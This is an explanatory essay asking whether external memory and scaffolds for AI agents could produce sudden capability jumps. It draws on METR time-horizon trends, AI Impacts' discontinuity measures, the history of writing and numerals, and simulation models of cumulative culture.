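# Whether external memory and scaffolding produce sudden jumps in the capability of AI agents

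## What the question is and what would count as a jump

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it open files, run programs, search the web, and carry on from one step to the next. A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software also lets it write notes to files and read them back later, roughly as people do with notebooks. Writing and notation greatly extended what people could do without requiring their brains to change. Some observers expect similar additions to make agents much more capable, perhaps suddenly, with no change to the model itself.

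Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the comparison in September 2026 by way of three kinds of learning. Biological evolution is slow and permanent. Speech is effective but lossy, and Thompson likens it to the limited stretch of text that a language model can read at once. Writing is what made learning "extendable and scalable". Thompson then turns to Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic launched in early 2025. Claude Code kept copious notes in text files, and the model could load those files again at any time to stay on task or pick up old work. To Thompson this was a very crude form of memory, and a way to simulate continuous learning while the model itself stayed "frozen in time". (Thompson draws the analogy with some reluctance, and does not count such a system as artificial general intelligence, or AGI.)

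That argument concerns how much writing things down adds, but not how quickly. Even a very large gain can come gradually, over years of tinkering. The timing matters because forecasters often extrapolate from the computing power used to train models and from each new model's test results. If better software could add years of progress to an existing model, forecasters could not predict that gain from those trends.

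### How an agent works

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. After that the weights stay fixed, however long the model works and however often a user corrects it in conversation. Thompson saw the effect of this while planning a home server. The model's training data ended in January 2026, and computer memory had become far more expensive by August, but the model kept advising Thompson to wait because prices would surely come down soon.

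Anything else the model takes into account has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one step. This includes the instructions, the contents of every file the agent opens, and the output of every command it runs. When a long job fills the window, the software around the model typically deletes the oldest text or replaces it with a summary.

That software is the scaffold, which some engineers call a harness. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities. The definition normally excludes changes to the model's internals, such as further training. A minimal scaffold is a loop in which the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model proposes the next action. The usual example is ReAct.

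Larger scaffolds add other components to the loop. External memory consists of notes and other files kept outside the context window, so they remain when text is deleted from the window. Retrieval finds the relevant part of that memory and copies it back into the window, which matters once the notes are too long to fit. Tools handle what the model does badly or cannot do alone, such as exact arithmetic on a long column of figures. A scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are further runs of a model that each do part of the job in a fresh window and return a short result.

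Suppose a company's sales report shows a total for March that is too low, and someone asks an agent to find out why. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available actions. The model first requests to open the report program, and the scaffold pastes the code into the context window. The agent then runs the program, which adds three pages of figures to the window. The program seems to stop counting on the 30th of each month, so the agent changes the cut-off to the 31st. The March total is now correct, but the program crashes on April. The agent undoes the change, then opens more files and runs more trials until the window is full and the scaffold deletes the oldest text, including the record of the failed repair. The cut-off at the 30th now looks as suspicious as it did the first time, and the agent is likely to change it to the 31st again.

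Now add a notes file. The scaffold's standing instructions tell the model to log each attempt, and the scaffold places the log at the top of the window at every step. After the failed repair the log gains one line: the 31st fixes March but crashes April; undone; try computing the length of each month. The line takes up about twenty words where the original episode took several pages, and it is still there when the pages have gone. It is there the next morning too, when a new session starts with an empty window. The weights are the same in both versions of the story. (Notes can also do harm. Had the agent logged that the cut-off was fine, every later step would have started from that mistake.)

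### Years, months and the length of tasks

Some people at first expected progress in scaffolds to be very fast and almost effortless, perhaps fast enough to produce AGI, but according to AISafety.info it was slower than that. So it helps to decide in advance what would count as a jump.

AI Impacts, a research group, gives the most explicit yardstick in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of technology for abrupt advances. The group measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years early the advance arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 today has added 200 units. That equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of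 100 years or more large. It calls a jump "robust" only if the old trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside it, and it admits that this judgment is subjective. The result also depends on which trend line is chosen. The size of British warships shows many jumps of over ten years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth.

The trend forecasters cite most for AI agents is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, while working at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names took three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and rewriting part of a trading program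 to run about thirty times faster took eight hours. They then ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success rate against human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task is also different from a series of short ones, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. METR's idea of a long task is debugging in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The agent with the March report is in that situation,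 which is why external memory might matter so much to this measure.

On the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. AI Impacts' categories measure jumps in years of progress, which is too coarse for this trend. A moderate discontinuity requires ten years, longer than the whole series. At a more recent doubling time of 89 days, ten years holds 41 doublings, a factor of more than two trillion. That would turn a five-hour horizon into one of over a billion years, which no scaffold or model will do. A jump that arrives one year early would still upset every plan based on the trend, so months are the better unit for AI.

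### Two things that look like jumps

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress with no sudden change in level. According to AI Impacts, book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 years shortly after the printing press. In a January revision of its estimates, METR (2026) also found faster recent growth in the time horizon, which doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this change depends on which tasks are in the test, since the older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

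Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to around 135 without "any very large jumps". By late 2026 the acceleration was clearer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

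A change of slope is as important as a jump. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 98, then after one year the horizon is 3.6 times longer than it would have been on the old trend, and the gap keeps widening. A one-off jump of 3.6 times produces the same gain over the old trend on the first day, but that ratio then stays fixed. In practice, a change of slope gives warning, because someone who checks the trend every few months will see the change while it is still under way.

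A threshold effect is a different kind of illusion. Here a task goes from nearly always failed to usually done because some underlying quantity passed a certain value, and the quantity itself may have grown quite smoothly. The curve that METR fits shows how. As METR (2026) set it out in a March note on modelling assumptions, it amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task in human time, h the agent's 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. Now fix attention on one eight-hour task and let h grow. The chance of success is 20% when the horizon is 1.6 hours, 50% at eight hours and 80% at 40 hours. At 89 days per doubling the whole passage takes under fourteen months, and at no point does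 the horizon leave its trend.

Success rates on individual tasks can rise faster than this average. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 (horizon about 2 hours 17 minutes) always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Someone responsible for one such task might well see a breakthrough in a quarter when the average improved at its usual rate. The effect can be stronger in work that chains many steps together, because errors compound.

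### Three conditions for a jump in agents

To count as a jump in agent capability, a gain from a scaffold or memory system must appear in the best available system, depart from the prior trend, and arrive quickly.

The best available system matters as a baseline because a new scaffold can look impressive beside a poor one. Suppose a minimal scaffold scores 40% on a benchmark and a new scaffold with the same model scores 68%. If the best agent already available scored 65%, the frontier has moved by three points, and the other 25 points of the gain come from using a weak baseline. Experiments that hold the model fixed are still the right way to learn what a scaffold contributes, but they don't show how far it moved the frontier.

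Departure from the trend is a strict test because the trend already includes scaffolds. Each agent on METR's chart is a model plus a scaffold, which METR chooses to suit the model from a list that includes ReAct, Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). The slope therefore includes years of routine improvement in notes, tools and control loops, and only an improvement beyond the routine kind would show up as a jump.

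A jump differs from a change of slope in how quickly the progress arrives. Suppose that scaffolds contribute fourteen months' worth of extra progress. If engineers accumulate it through small fixes over fourteen months, the field moves at double its usual pace during that time, but if it comes in one release, it is a jump. A jump is easiest to imagine where there is an overhang, meaning ability that a model already has but that current scaffolds do not bring out. A new scaffold could bring out that ability without any further training, and new software can spread in days.

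### Turning gains into months

Studies of scaffolds report gains in different units, which makes the conditions above hard to apply. Gains in time horizon can be converted to months of ordinary progress. If the horizon doubles every d months, a scaffold that multiplies it by g is worth d × log2(g) months, because multiplying by g takes log2(g) doublings. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, or about 2.9 months, a scaffold that doubles the horizon is worth 2.9 months of ordinary progress, and one that quadruples it is worth 5.8.

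| Scaffold multiplies the horizon by | Worth at 196 days per doubling | Worth at 131 days | Worth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 months | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 | 6.4 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 | 12.9 months | 8.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 21.4 months | 14.3 months | 9.7 months |

The same gain from a scaffold equals fewer months of progress as the field speeds up. When the horizon doubled every 196 days, a scaffold had to multiply it by 3.6 to match a year of progress; with a doubling time of 89 days, it has to multiply it by about 17. The smallest gains in the table are hard to distinguish from the normal gap between model releases, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

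For benchmarks that report a percentage, the conversion to months uses division instead of a logarithm. If the best score has been rising by 2 points a month, a 28-point gain equals 14 months of progress. (In the example above, the frontier really moved three points, which equals six weeks.) This method works in the middle of the range but not near the top, where scores flatten because few unsolved tasks remain.

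Both conversions wrongly assume that equal steps on the scale are equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the formula converts each tenfold gain to 9.7 months. The conversions will therefore overstate the gain from a scaffold that lifts a weak model through that flat region.

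Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so there is no firm basis for calling some gains big leaps and others small increments. That seems right about the size of a leap in the abstract, but we can avoid much of this problem by measuring gains in months, using the dates when the best agents reached each level. If a new scaffold brings a January model up to the level that the best agents reached the following October, the gain is nine months on any scale that ranks agents correctly, even if its steps are unequal. This method only works in hindsight, for levels that the best agents have since reached.

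The remaining problem is noise, which is worst at the frontier, where a jump would matter most. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor cancels out of g, which helps when comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks.

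It is harder to tell whether a new record is ahead of the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous best, Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, that gain puts Opus 4.6 about five weeks ahead of trend, after subtracting the two and a half months between the releases. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from more than two months behind the trend to more than eight months ahead. This range treats the figure for Opus 4.5 as exact, so the full uncertainty is larger. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. In November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities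 also "are getting harder to measure".

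## What writing and notation did for human thought

The record of AI agents covers only a few years, while writing is more than five thousand years old. Human brains have changed little in that time, so the history of writing is the longest record of what external memory adds to a mind that otherwise stays the same. Scholars have argued about what writing does to thought since Plato, who had Socrates warn that it would make people forgetful because they would rely on marks outside themselves instead of remembering. Most modern writers on the subject were more hopeful and believed that literacy leads to higher forms of thought.

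### The claim that writing restructured thought

Jack Goody, a British anthropologist, made the best-known case for that view. Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, argued that the alphabet gave the ancient Greeks new categories of understanding and new logical operations. Part of their argument was that people without records tend to forget the parts of their past that no longer matter to them, a process known as structural amnesia. In the Gonja state, in what is now Ghana, British officials around 1900 wrote down a story in which the founder had seven sons, one for each division of the state. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had gone, and people told the story with five sons. When an old version survives on paper, people can compare it with the new one, which made historical inquiry and scepticism possible, according to The Guardian's *Sir Jack Goody obituary*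 (2015).

In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), Goody turned from the alphabet to the layout of the page. A list takes words out of sentences and puts a boundary around them. A clerk with a column headed "livestock" has to decide whether hens belong in it, which someone telling a neighbour what is in the barn never has to do. In a table, an empty cell also shows that something is missing. On this view, writing is more than a code for speech, and *Sur La Raison graphique*, a French article on the book, treats it as a specific way of producing thought.

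In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), the Canadian psychologist Merlin Donald described human thinking as passing from skilled imitation to speech and then to "external symbolic storage", meaning writing and the other lasting marks that people use to keep information outside their heads. Written records can last for centuries, and readers can copy, reorder and correct them, whereas memories in the brain fade and are hard to rearrange. Donald thought the move to external storage was comparable to the arrival of speech, but that it began very gradually and sped up later.

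Goody and Donald reasoned mostly from the history of whole cultures, which is weak evidence about any one person's mind. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield tested individual children, asking Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects into groups and explain their choices. Those who attended school switched more readily between colour, shape and use, and gave their reasons in full sentences. Greenfield credited written language, but the children who could read had also been to school, where they had learned much besides reading.

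### Literacy without schooling among the Vai

Separating the effects of literacy from those of schooling requires studying people who can read but never went to school. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found such people in the 1970s among the Vai, a farming people in north-western Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with about 200 characters, each standing for a syllable. Learners pick it up from a friend or relative in two weeks to two months, without a school or professional teacher. Other Vai had learned Arabic script in Qur'anic classes, and a few had learned English in government or mission schools. The shares were about 20% for Vai, 16% for Arabic and 6% for English, according to LCHC's *Chapter 3*, a later history by Cole's research group.

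In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like Greenfield's. People with more years of schooling scored higher, but those who could read Vai did no better than neighbours who could not read at all. They then tested a narrower idea, that reading makes people more aware of language itself, by asking people to define words, reason through syllogisms and say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks, mainly at explaining mistakes in grammar. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated, so there seemed to be no general awareness of language for reading to improve.

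After a year with little to show for it, the pair started again from what the Vai actually did with writing. Mostly they wrote letters, between one and forty a month, which often travelled by taxi. The writer of a good letter says at the start what it is about, since the reader cannot ask. Scribner and Cole therefore taught people a simple board game and had them explain it to someone who had never seen the board. Vai readers gave much more of the necessary information than nonreaders did, and they almost always began with a general description of the game. (High-school students did better still.)

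Reading the script also takes an unusual skill, because it has no gaps between words and no marks for tone. Readers say the syllables aloud in different ways until they recognize the words. Experienced readers were the best at understanding recorded sentences spoken one syllable at a time, but they did no better than other literate people when the speaker paused between whole words. *Unpackaging literacy* (1978), a companion paper by Scribner and Cole, adds a memory test. Qur'anic students, who begin by learning verses in order, beat Vai readers at recalling a list that grew by one word on each of 16 trials, but were no better at retelling a story or recalling words in any order.

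These results are strong evidence against the idea that learning to write makes a person a better reasoner in general. They are less informative about what writing does for a society, because the Vai made limited use of it. The Vai rarely circulated texts or read to learn something new, and 78% of the literate people interviewed had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. After a century and a half with their own script, production and trade went on much as before. Scribner and Cole also pointed out that a way of thinking might begin in writing and later be taught by talking, which a comparison of neighbours in one village would miss.

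As Scribner and Cole describe the tasks, people also did them without notes. They sorted, listened, recalled and dictated, so the tests measured any lasting effect of literacy on their thinking. An agent's notes file doesn't change the model, so an agent using one is more like a person who still has the paper in front of them.

### Long multiplication on paper and in the head

Take 347 × 86, worked in the usual way:

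```
      347
    ×  86
    -----
     2082
    27760
    -----
    29842
```

To multiply 347 by 86 on paper, a person starts with 6 × 7 = 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Next, 6 × 4 = 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The first row comes to 2082 and the second row (for the 80) to 27760, and the two add up to 29842. While filling in the rows, the person attends to two digits and a carry at a time. The paper holds the original numbers, the finished first row and the completed part of the second, and the columns show which digits are tens and which are hundreds.

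Someone doing this multiplication in their head has to remember nine digits just before the last step of the second row, which is 8 × 3 plus a carried 3. These are the 2082 from the first row, the 7 and 6 already worked out for the second, the 8 and 3 waiting to be multiplied, and the carry. Even someone who forgets each digit once it is no longer needed has to remember all nine, and keep them in order while doing more arithmetic.

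Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a hundred single-digit products. On paper, the hundredth is no harder than the first, but hardly anyone could finish the calculation in their head. With a pencil and paper, someone who knows the times table can go from finding the problem impossible to finding it tedious in a single day. This is a threshold effect, because the person's skill with single digits stays the same but they now have enough storage for the task. They can still make slips, and someone who gets each product right 99% of the time will get all hundred right only 37% of the time, unless they check their work.

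The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described such tools in a 1991 essay on cognitive artifacts. Seen from outside, a pilot with a checklist has a better memory than one without. The checklist changes the pilot's task without improving the pilot's own memory. Someone has to write the list beforehand, and the pilot has to remember to consult it and read each item correctly. Any of these steps can go wrong, as they can when an agent uses notes.

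David Kirsh, another cognitive scientist, studied how people rearrange their surroundings so they have less to work out. In 1994 Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported that players of the video game Tetris often turn a falling piece on the screen to see whether it will fit. Pressing the button takes about a third of a second, whereas imagining the turn takes about a second.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) formally separates what a system knows from the working space it uses to calculate. Under its definition, a system knows multiplication if a description of fixed length produces correct answers for numbers of any size. The method taught in school passes this test, but a table of products fails because it has to grow with the numbers. The description doesn't include working space, so by this definition pencil and paper add nothing to what a person knows about multiplication,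 even though they let the person apply the method to larger numbers.

### What a better notation adds

How much paper helps also depends on the notation people use. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) examines why 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although both stand for the same problem. Its explanation is that the notation determines which steps a person can do by looking and which they must do mentally. In 447, the middle digit means forty because its shape represents four and its position, which is visible on the page, represents ten. The Greeks used unrelated letters for 4, 40 and 400, so to multiply they had to split each letter mentally into a digit and a power of ten. Zhang and Norman divide multiplication into five steps, all of which take place in the mind with Greek numerals. With Arabic numerals, people do three of the steps on the page and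 only have to recognise the digits and recall the times table.

This fits the framework in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994), in which written marks and a person's knowledge jointly represent the problem. A notation may reduce the effort of working with the marks but require more memorising, or the reverse. Roman numerals are long (447 is CCCCXXXXVII in the style that Zhang and Norman use), but a person can add two of them without memorising an addition table, by pooling the signs and swapping every five Is for a V. A larger base makes numerals shorter but the multiplication table larger. A full table has 3,600 entries in the Babylonian base of 60, compared with 100 in base ten.

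Hindu-Arabic numerals spread slowly through Europe, even though a merchant who learned them benefited straight away. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* dates their replacement of Roman numerals to between 1200 and 1500, and describes the exact reasons for it as still largely unknown.

### Five thousand years of writing

The longer history was just as slow. All but the last two dates below could be off by a century or more, and the first by much more.

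| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 8000 BC | Small clay tokens in the Near East, probably for counting goods |
| 3300 BC | Proto-cuneiform tablets at Uruk, in what is now Iraq: mostly accounts, with some lists of words |
| 2600 BC | The earliest known Sumerian literature, including hymns and collections of advice |
| 2000 BC | Place-value numbers in base 60, and soon a rich school mathematics |
| 800 BC | The Greek alphabet |
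| AD 600 | Decimal place-value numerals in India |
| AD 1200–1500 | Hindu-Arabic numerals replace Roman ones in Europe |
| AD 1450 | Printing with movable metal type in Europe |

According to one well-known theory, writing developed directly from the tokens, though specialists dispute this. The first tablets recorded quantities of grain, beer and livestock and the officials responsible for them, not speech. People wrote little else for some 700 years before the earliest surviving literature. Place-value arithmetic, the item on the list closest to an improvement in thinking itself, appeared about 1,300 years after the first tablets, and the printing press more than 4,700 years after them.

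These dates make a single large jump unlikely, but they cannot rule out smaller ones. Where the surviving texts are generations apart, a change that took twenty years looks the same as one that took two hundred. Clay lasts, but wood and papyrus rot, so the earliest surviving example of anything may be much later than the first.

Cause is even harder to establish than timing. Writing appeared at Uruk along with a large city and a temple administration, and schools for scribes followed. Any of these could have produced the later advances, and the city's need for accounts probably helped produce writing itself. In theory, formal models can isolate the effect of writing by treating it as a lower rate of knowledge loss. The Vai are an especially useful case because they had a script without the cities or the schools, and the script alone changed rather little.

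### The printing press and the base rate of jumps

Printing left better records. *Historic trends in book production* (AI Impacts, 2020) looked for jumps using estimates from *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009), which reconstructs thirteen centuries of book production in Western Europe. The series has five jumps of more than ten years: 161 years in AD 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Three came before the press existed. The data also has only one point per century up to 1500 and one per half-century after that, so people alive at the time might not have noticed a hundred-year jump. The change of slope already mentioned is clearer, but even its size is uncertain because the manuscript estimates depend on many corrections.

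Printing abruptly reduced the labour cost of copying a book, by a factor of 341 according to one estimate cited by AI Impacts. Other measures changed more slowly. Productivity in book production rose twentyfold over the first two hundred years of printing, by another estimate, and Dutch book prices fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. English prices also dropped sharply, but they may have dropped by a similar amount around 1350, when paper replaced parchment. The earlier drop is uncertain because only 32 prices are recorded from before 1450.

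A sudden improvement in the printing press could show up as only a change of slope in book production, because production also depended on slower social changes. In the Middle Ages, the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns accounted for almost 60% of the variation in book production per person. After the press, cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and larger print runs lowered prices further, but this feedback took generations. AI Impacts would have preferred to study pages produced per worker per hour, where a jump would be easiest to see, but found no data that went back far enough.

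AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them (53%) had a jump worth ten or more years of progress. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain such a jump, so this share is a loose upper bound for technology in general. Twelve trends had a large, robust jump, and the printing press caused none of these jumps. Such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend and occurred about once per thousand years. Two of the trends concerned AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and image-labelling errors around the time of the neural network AlexNet in 2012. Neither had a ten-year jump, although ten years is a very coarse threshold for fields that move so fast.

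One of the large jumps came from fairly steady progress. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which put the speed of carrying a military load over the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had been able to fly far enough to cross the ocean, so sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record all at once. Similarly, years of practice with the times table don't help a person multiply ten-digit numbers until they have somewhere to write.

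## What mathematical models of cultural evolution predict

In a computer simulation, a researcher can change how quickly a population forgets things and keep everything else the same. This separates the effects of writing from those of cities and schools, which historical evidence doesn't allow. Biologists and anthropologists have built many such simulations to explain cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows over generations because each learner starts from what earlier ones worked out.

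Over the very long run, the number of prehistoric tool types grew roughly exponentially. But the growth came in short bursts of invention separated by long periods of little change, and some peoples lost whole sets of skills. Researchers usually explained the bursts by causes outside culture, such as a shift in climate or a better brain.

### Bursts with no outside cause

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, produced the same pattern from invention and forgetting alone. They simulated a population of fixed size in which each person has a small chance, at every time step, of making a "lucky leap", a groundbreaking invention that doesn't depend on existing tools. If the leap is a fishing net, for example, it becomes worth inventing a weight to sink it, and someone may borrow the principle to catch animals on land. Each leap makes between one and twenty related tools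 possible, and people invent these far more readily than they make leaps. A new leap can also combine with existing tools. Some of the combinations are useful, and people forget the rest at once.

One published run has 100 people, each with a 0.002 chance of a leap per step, so a leap occurs about once every five steps. Each leap makes an average of 10.5 related tools possible. Each of those has a 50% chance of appearing at each step, so about seven-eighths of them appear within three steps. Not counting losses from forgetting, the population gains an average of 2.3 tools per step, but they come in clumps of about a dozen, separated by quiet periods that last until the next leap.

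Later bursts are larger because each new leap can combine with any earlier one, and the tenth leap has only nine to combine with while the hundredth has 99. The number of tools grows roughly as the square of time if leaps combine only with other leaps, and exponentially if they can also combine with earlier combinations.

People also forget tools at random, and a tool that many people know is less likely to disappear. When a leap disappears, its related tools and combinations go with it, as net weights would if people forgot how to make nets. Most losses are small, and someone soon reinvents the missing tool because people still need it. Occasionally a leap vanishes with everything attached to it, and recovery requires another rare, lucky invention. The more tools there are, the more can be lost. In most settings, losses eventually balance inventions, and the number of tools fluctuates around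 a steady state that Kolodny and colleagues call the cultural carrying capacity.

The bursts depend on related tools arriving much faster than leaps. When the three slowed these follow-up inventions, the curve became smoother. A single run can also look like a staircase over a few hundred time steps and a smooth curve over many thousands. The simulation shows that bursts don't need an outside cause, though any particular burst in prehistory may have had one. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) describes it as "increasingly recognised" that technology accumulates gradually between sudden leaps and drastic losses.

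### Writing as a cut in the loss rate

An ordinary leap causes a burst of new tools but does not change the steady-state number of tools. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, added rare inventions that do change it. Some increase the food supply, and so the population, as farming did. Others help people preserve knowledge. The main example is writing, which lowers the loss rate. Without any such invention, the number of tools in one simulated population settled near 480 and then fluctuated around that number.

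The paper gives formulas for the three stocks at the steady state:

leaps = N² × P_lucky / P_loss

related tools = N² × P_lucky × k / (2 × P_loss)

combinations = N⁴ × P_lucky² × P_useful / (2 × P_loss²)

N is the number of people, P_lucky is each person's chance of a leap per step, k is the average number of related tools per leap, and P_useful is the share of combinations that work. The population forgets any given tool with probability P_loss/N per step.

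The first formula gives the number of leaps at which gains equal losses. N people make N × P_lucky leaps per step and lose each existing leap with probability P_loss/N, so the two balance at N² × P_lucky / P_loss leaps. The second formula has a 2 because related tools can disappear either alone or along with their leap, which doubles their loss rate. The third squares P_loss because combinations come from pairs of leaps, and the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of leaps.

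Halving the loss rate therefore doubles the stock of leaps and quadruples the stock of combinations. Cutting it to a tenth multiplies the first by ten and the second by a hundred. (The formulas assume that people try out all related tools and combinations immediately, so they are a better guide to these proportions than to the count in a particular run.)

The researchers chose the size of the shift. Each loss-reducing invention in their simulations multiplied the loss rate by a random number between 0.5 and 0.9, a range they picked to make the figures easy to read. One invention could therefore at most double the steady-state stock of leaps. Timing also depended partly on luck. In two runs with identical settings, where the rare inventions raised the population, one curve rose in steps and the other rose fairly steadily. In the second run, the inventions happened to come so close together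 that each new one raised the plateau before the population had reached it.

A population can also lose writing, and its stock of tools then shrinks. Kolodny and colleagues think writing is more likely to be lost than farming, because only a few people may know how to write. The damage also takes many generations to show, and by then nobody may remember what would repair it.

### A ceiling that jumps and a stock that climbs

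A simpler equation shows how long the rise to a new steady state takes. Suppose a workshop learns g new lessons a week and forgets a share L of its existing lessons per week. If n is the number of lessons it knows, then

dn/dt = g − Ln

The stock stops growing when the workshop forgets lessons as fast as it learns them, which happens at n = g/L. With g = 10 and L = 0.5, a lesson survives for two weeks on average and the ceiling is 20 lessons. Now the workshop starts to write things down, and L falls to 0.05. A lesson then survives for 20 weeks on average, and the ceiling rises to 200. But the workshop still knows only 20 lessons on the day it buys the notebook, and from there the stock follows

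n(t) = 200 − 180e^(−0.05t)

| Weeks after the change | Lessons known |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 12 | 101 |
| 20 | 134 |
| 52 | 187 |

A sudden drop in the loss rate makes the stock of lessons climb gradually rather than jump. Before the change, the workshop learned ten lessons a week and forgot ten. Immediately afterwards it still learns ten but forgets only one, so the stock grows by nine lessons a week, and this growth slows as the stock gets larger. A bigger cut in the loss rate also makes the stock take longer to approach its ceiling. Closing 63% of the gap takes 1/L weeks, where L is the weekly loss rate, which is two weeks at the old rate and 20 at the new one. With no loss, there is no ceiling. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, which simulates culture, population and resources together, includes a run of this kind, in which culture grows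 much faster and keeps accumulating.

An observer might still call the workshop's progress a jump. Someone who visits once a year would find 20 lessons on one visit and 187 on the next. Kolodny and colleagues warn that patchy archaeological records can mislead in the same way. Someone who watches a single task could also see a threshold effect. A job that requires 100 lessons is impossible at the old ceiling and becomes possible in week 12, although nothing unusual happens to the stock of lessons that week.

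A real jump would occur if the lessons already existed somewhere else. Suppose the workshop obtains a neighbour's archive of 180 lessons. The limit of ten new lessons a week no longer applies, and the stock can grow as fast as people can read. This resembles an overhang, except that the unused ability is in the archive. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman extended their simulation to several populations that exchange migrants, and found that better connections between them could produce large bursts.

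AI Impacts measures a gain by converting it into years of progress at the earlier rate. This doesn't work well here because the old trend was flat and would never have reached 29 lessons, so even the first week's gain would count as infinitely many years of progress. For a stock that starts at a steady state, it is more useful to measure how quickly the gain arrived.

### When a small change in copying matters a great deal

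In the workshop, a slightly lower loss rate gives a slightly higher ceiling. Other simulations have a sharp threshold. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) describes simulated groups that each started with two of ten possible basic traits and went through 5,000 events. At each event, the group invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Useful traits tended to last longer. The loss rate, here the share of events that were losses, ranged from 0.2 to 0.7.

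Cumulative culture developed only when the loss rate was 0.5 or less. Above that level, some groups went through periods with no shared culture. As the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number, complexity and usefulness of traits jumped sharply. The loss rate by itself explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination. The rate of inventing from scratch made no significant difference.

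The threshold follows partly from arithmetic. Each event adds or removes one trait, so if a share r of the events are losses, the number of traits changes by 1 − 2r per event on average. That is zero at r = 0.5 and 0.2 at r = 0.4, or up to 1,000 traits over 5,000 events. Any process that adds or removes one thing at a time would behave this way. Better evidence comes from a second set of simulations, in which Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently and loss still mattered most. However, they had no measured rates to use, and they noted that nobody had data on how faithfully people or animals copy by different methods of learning.

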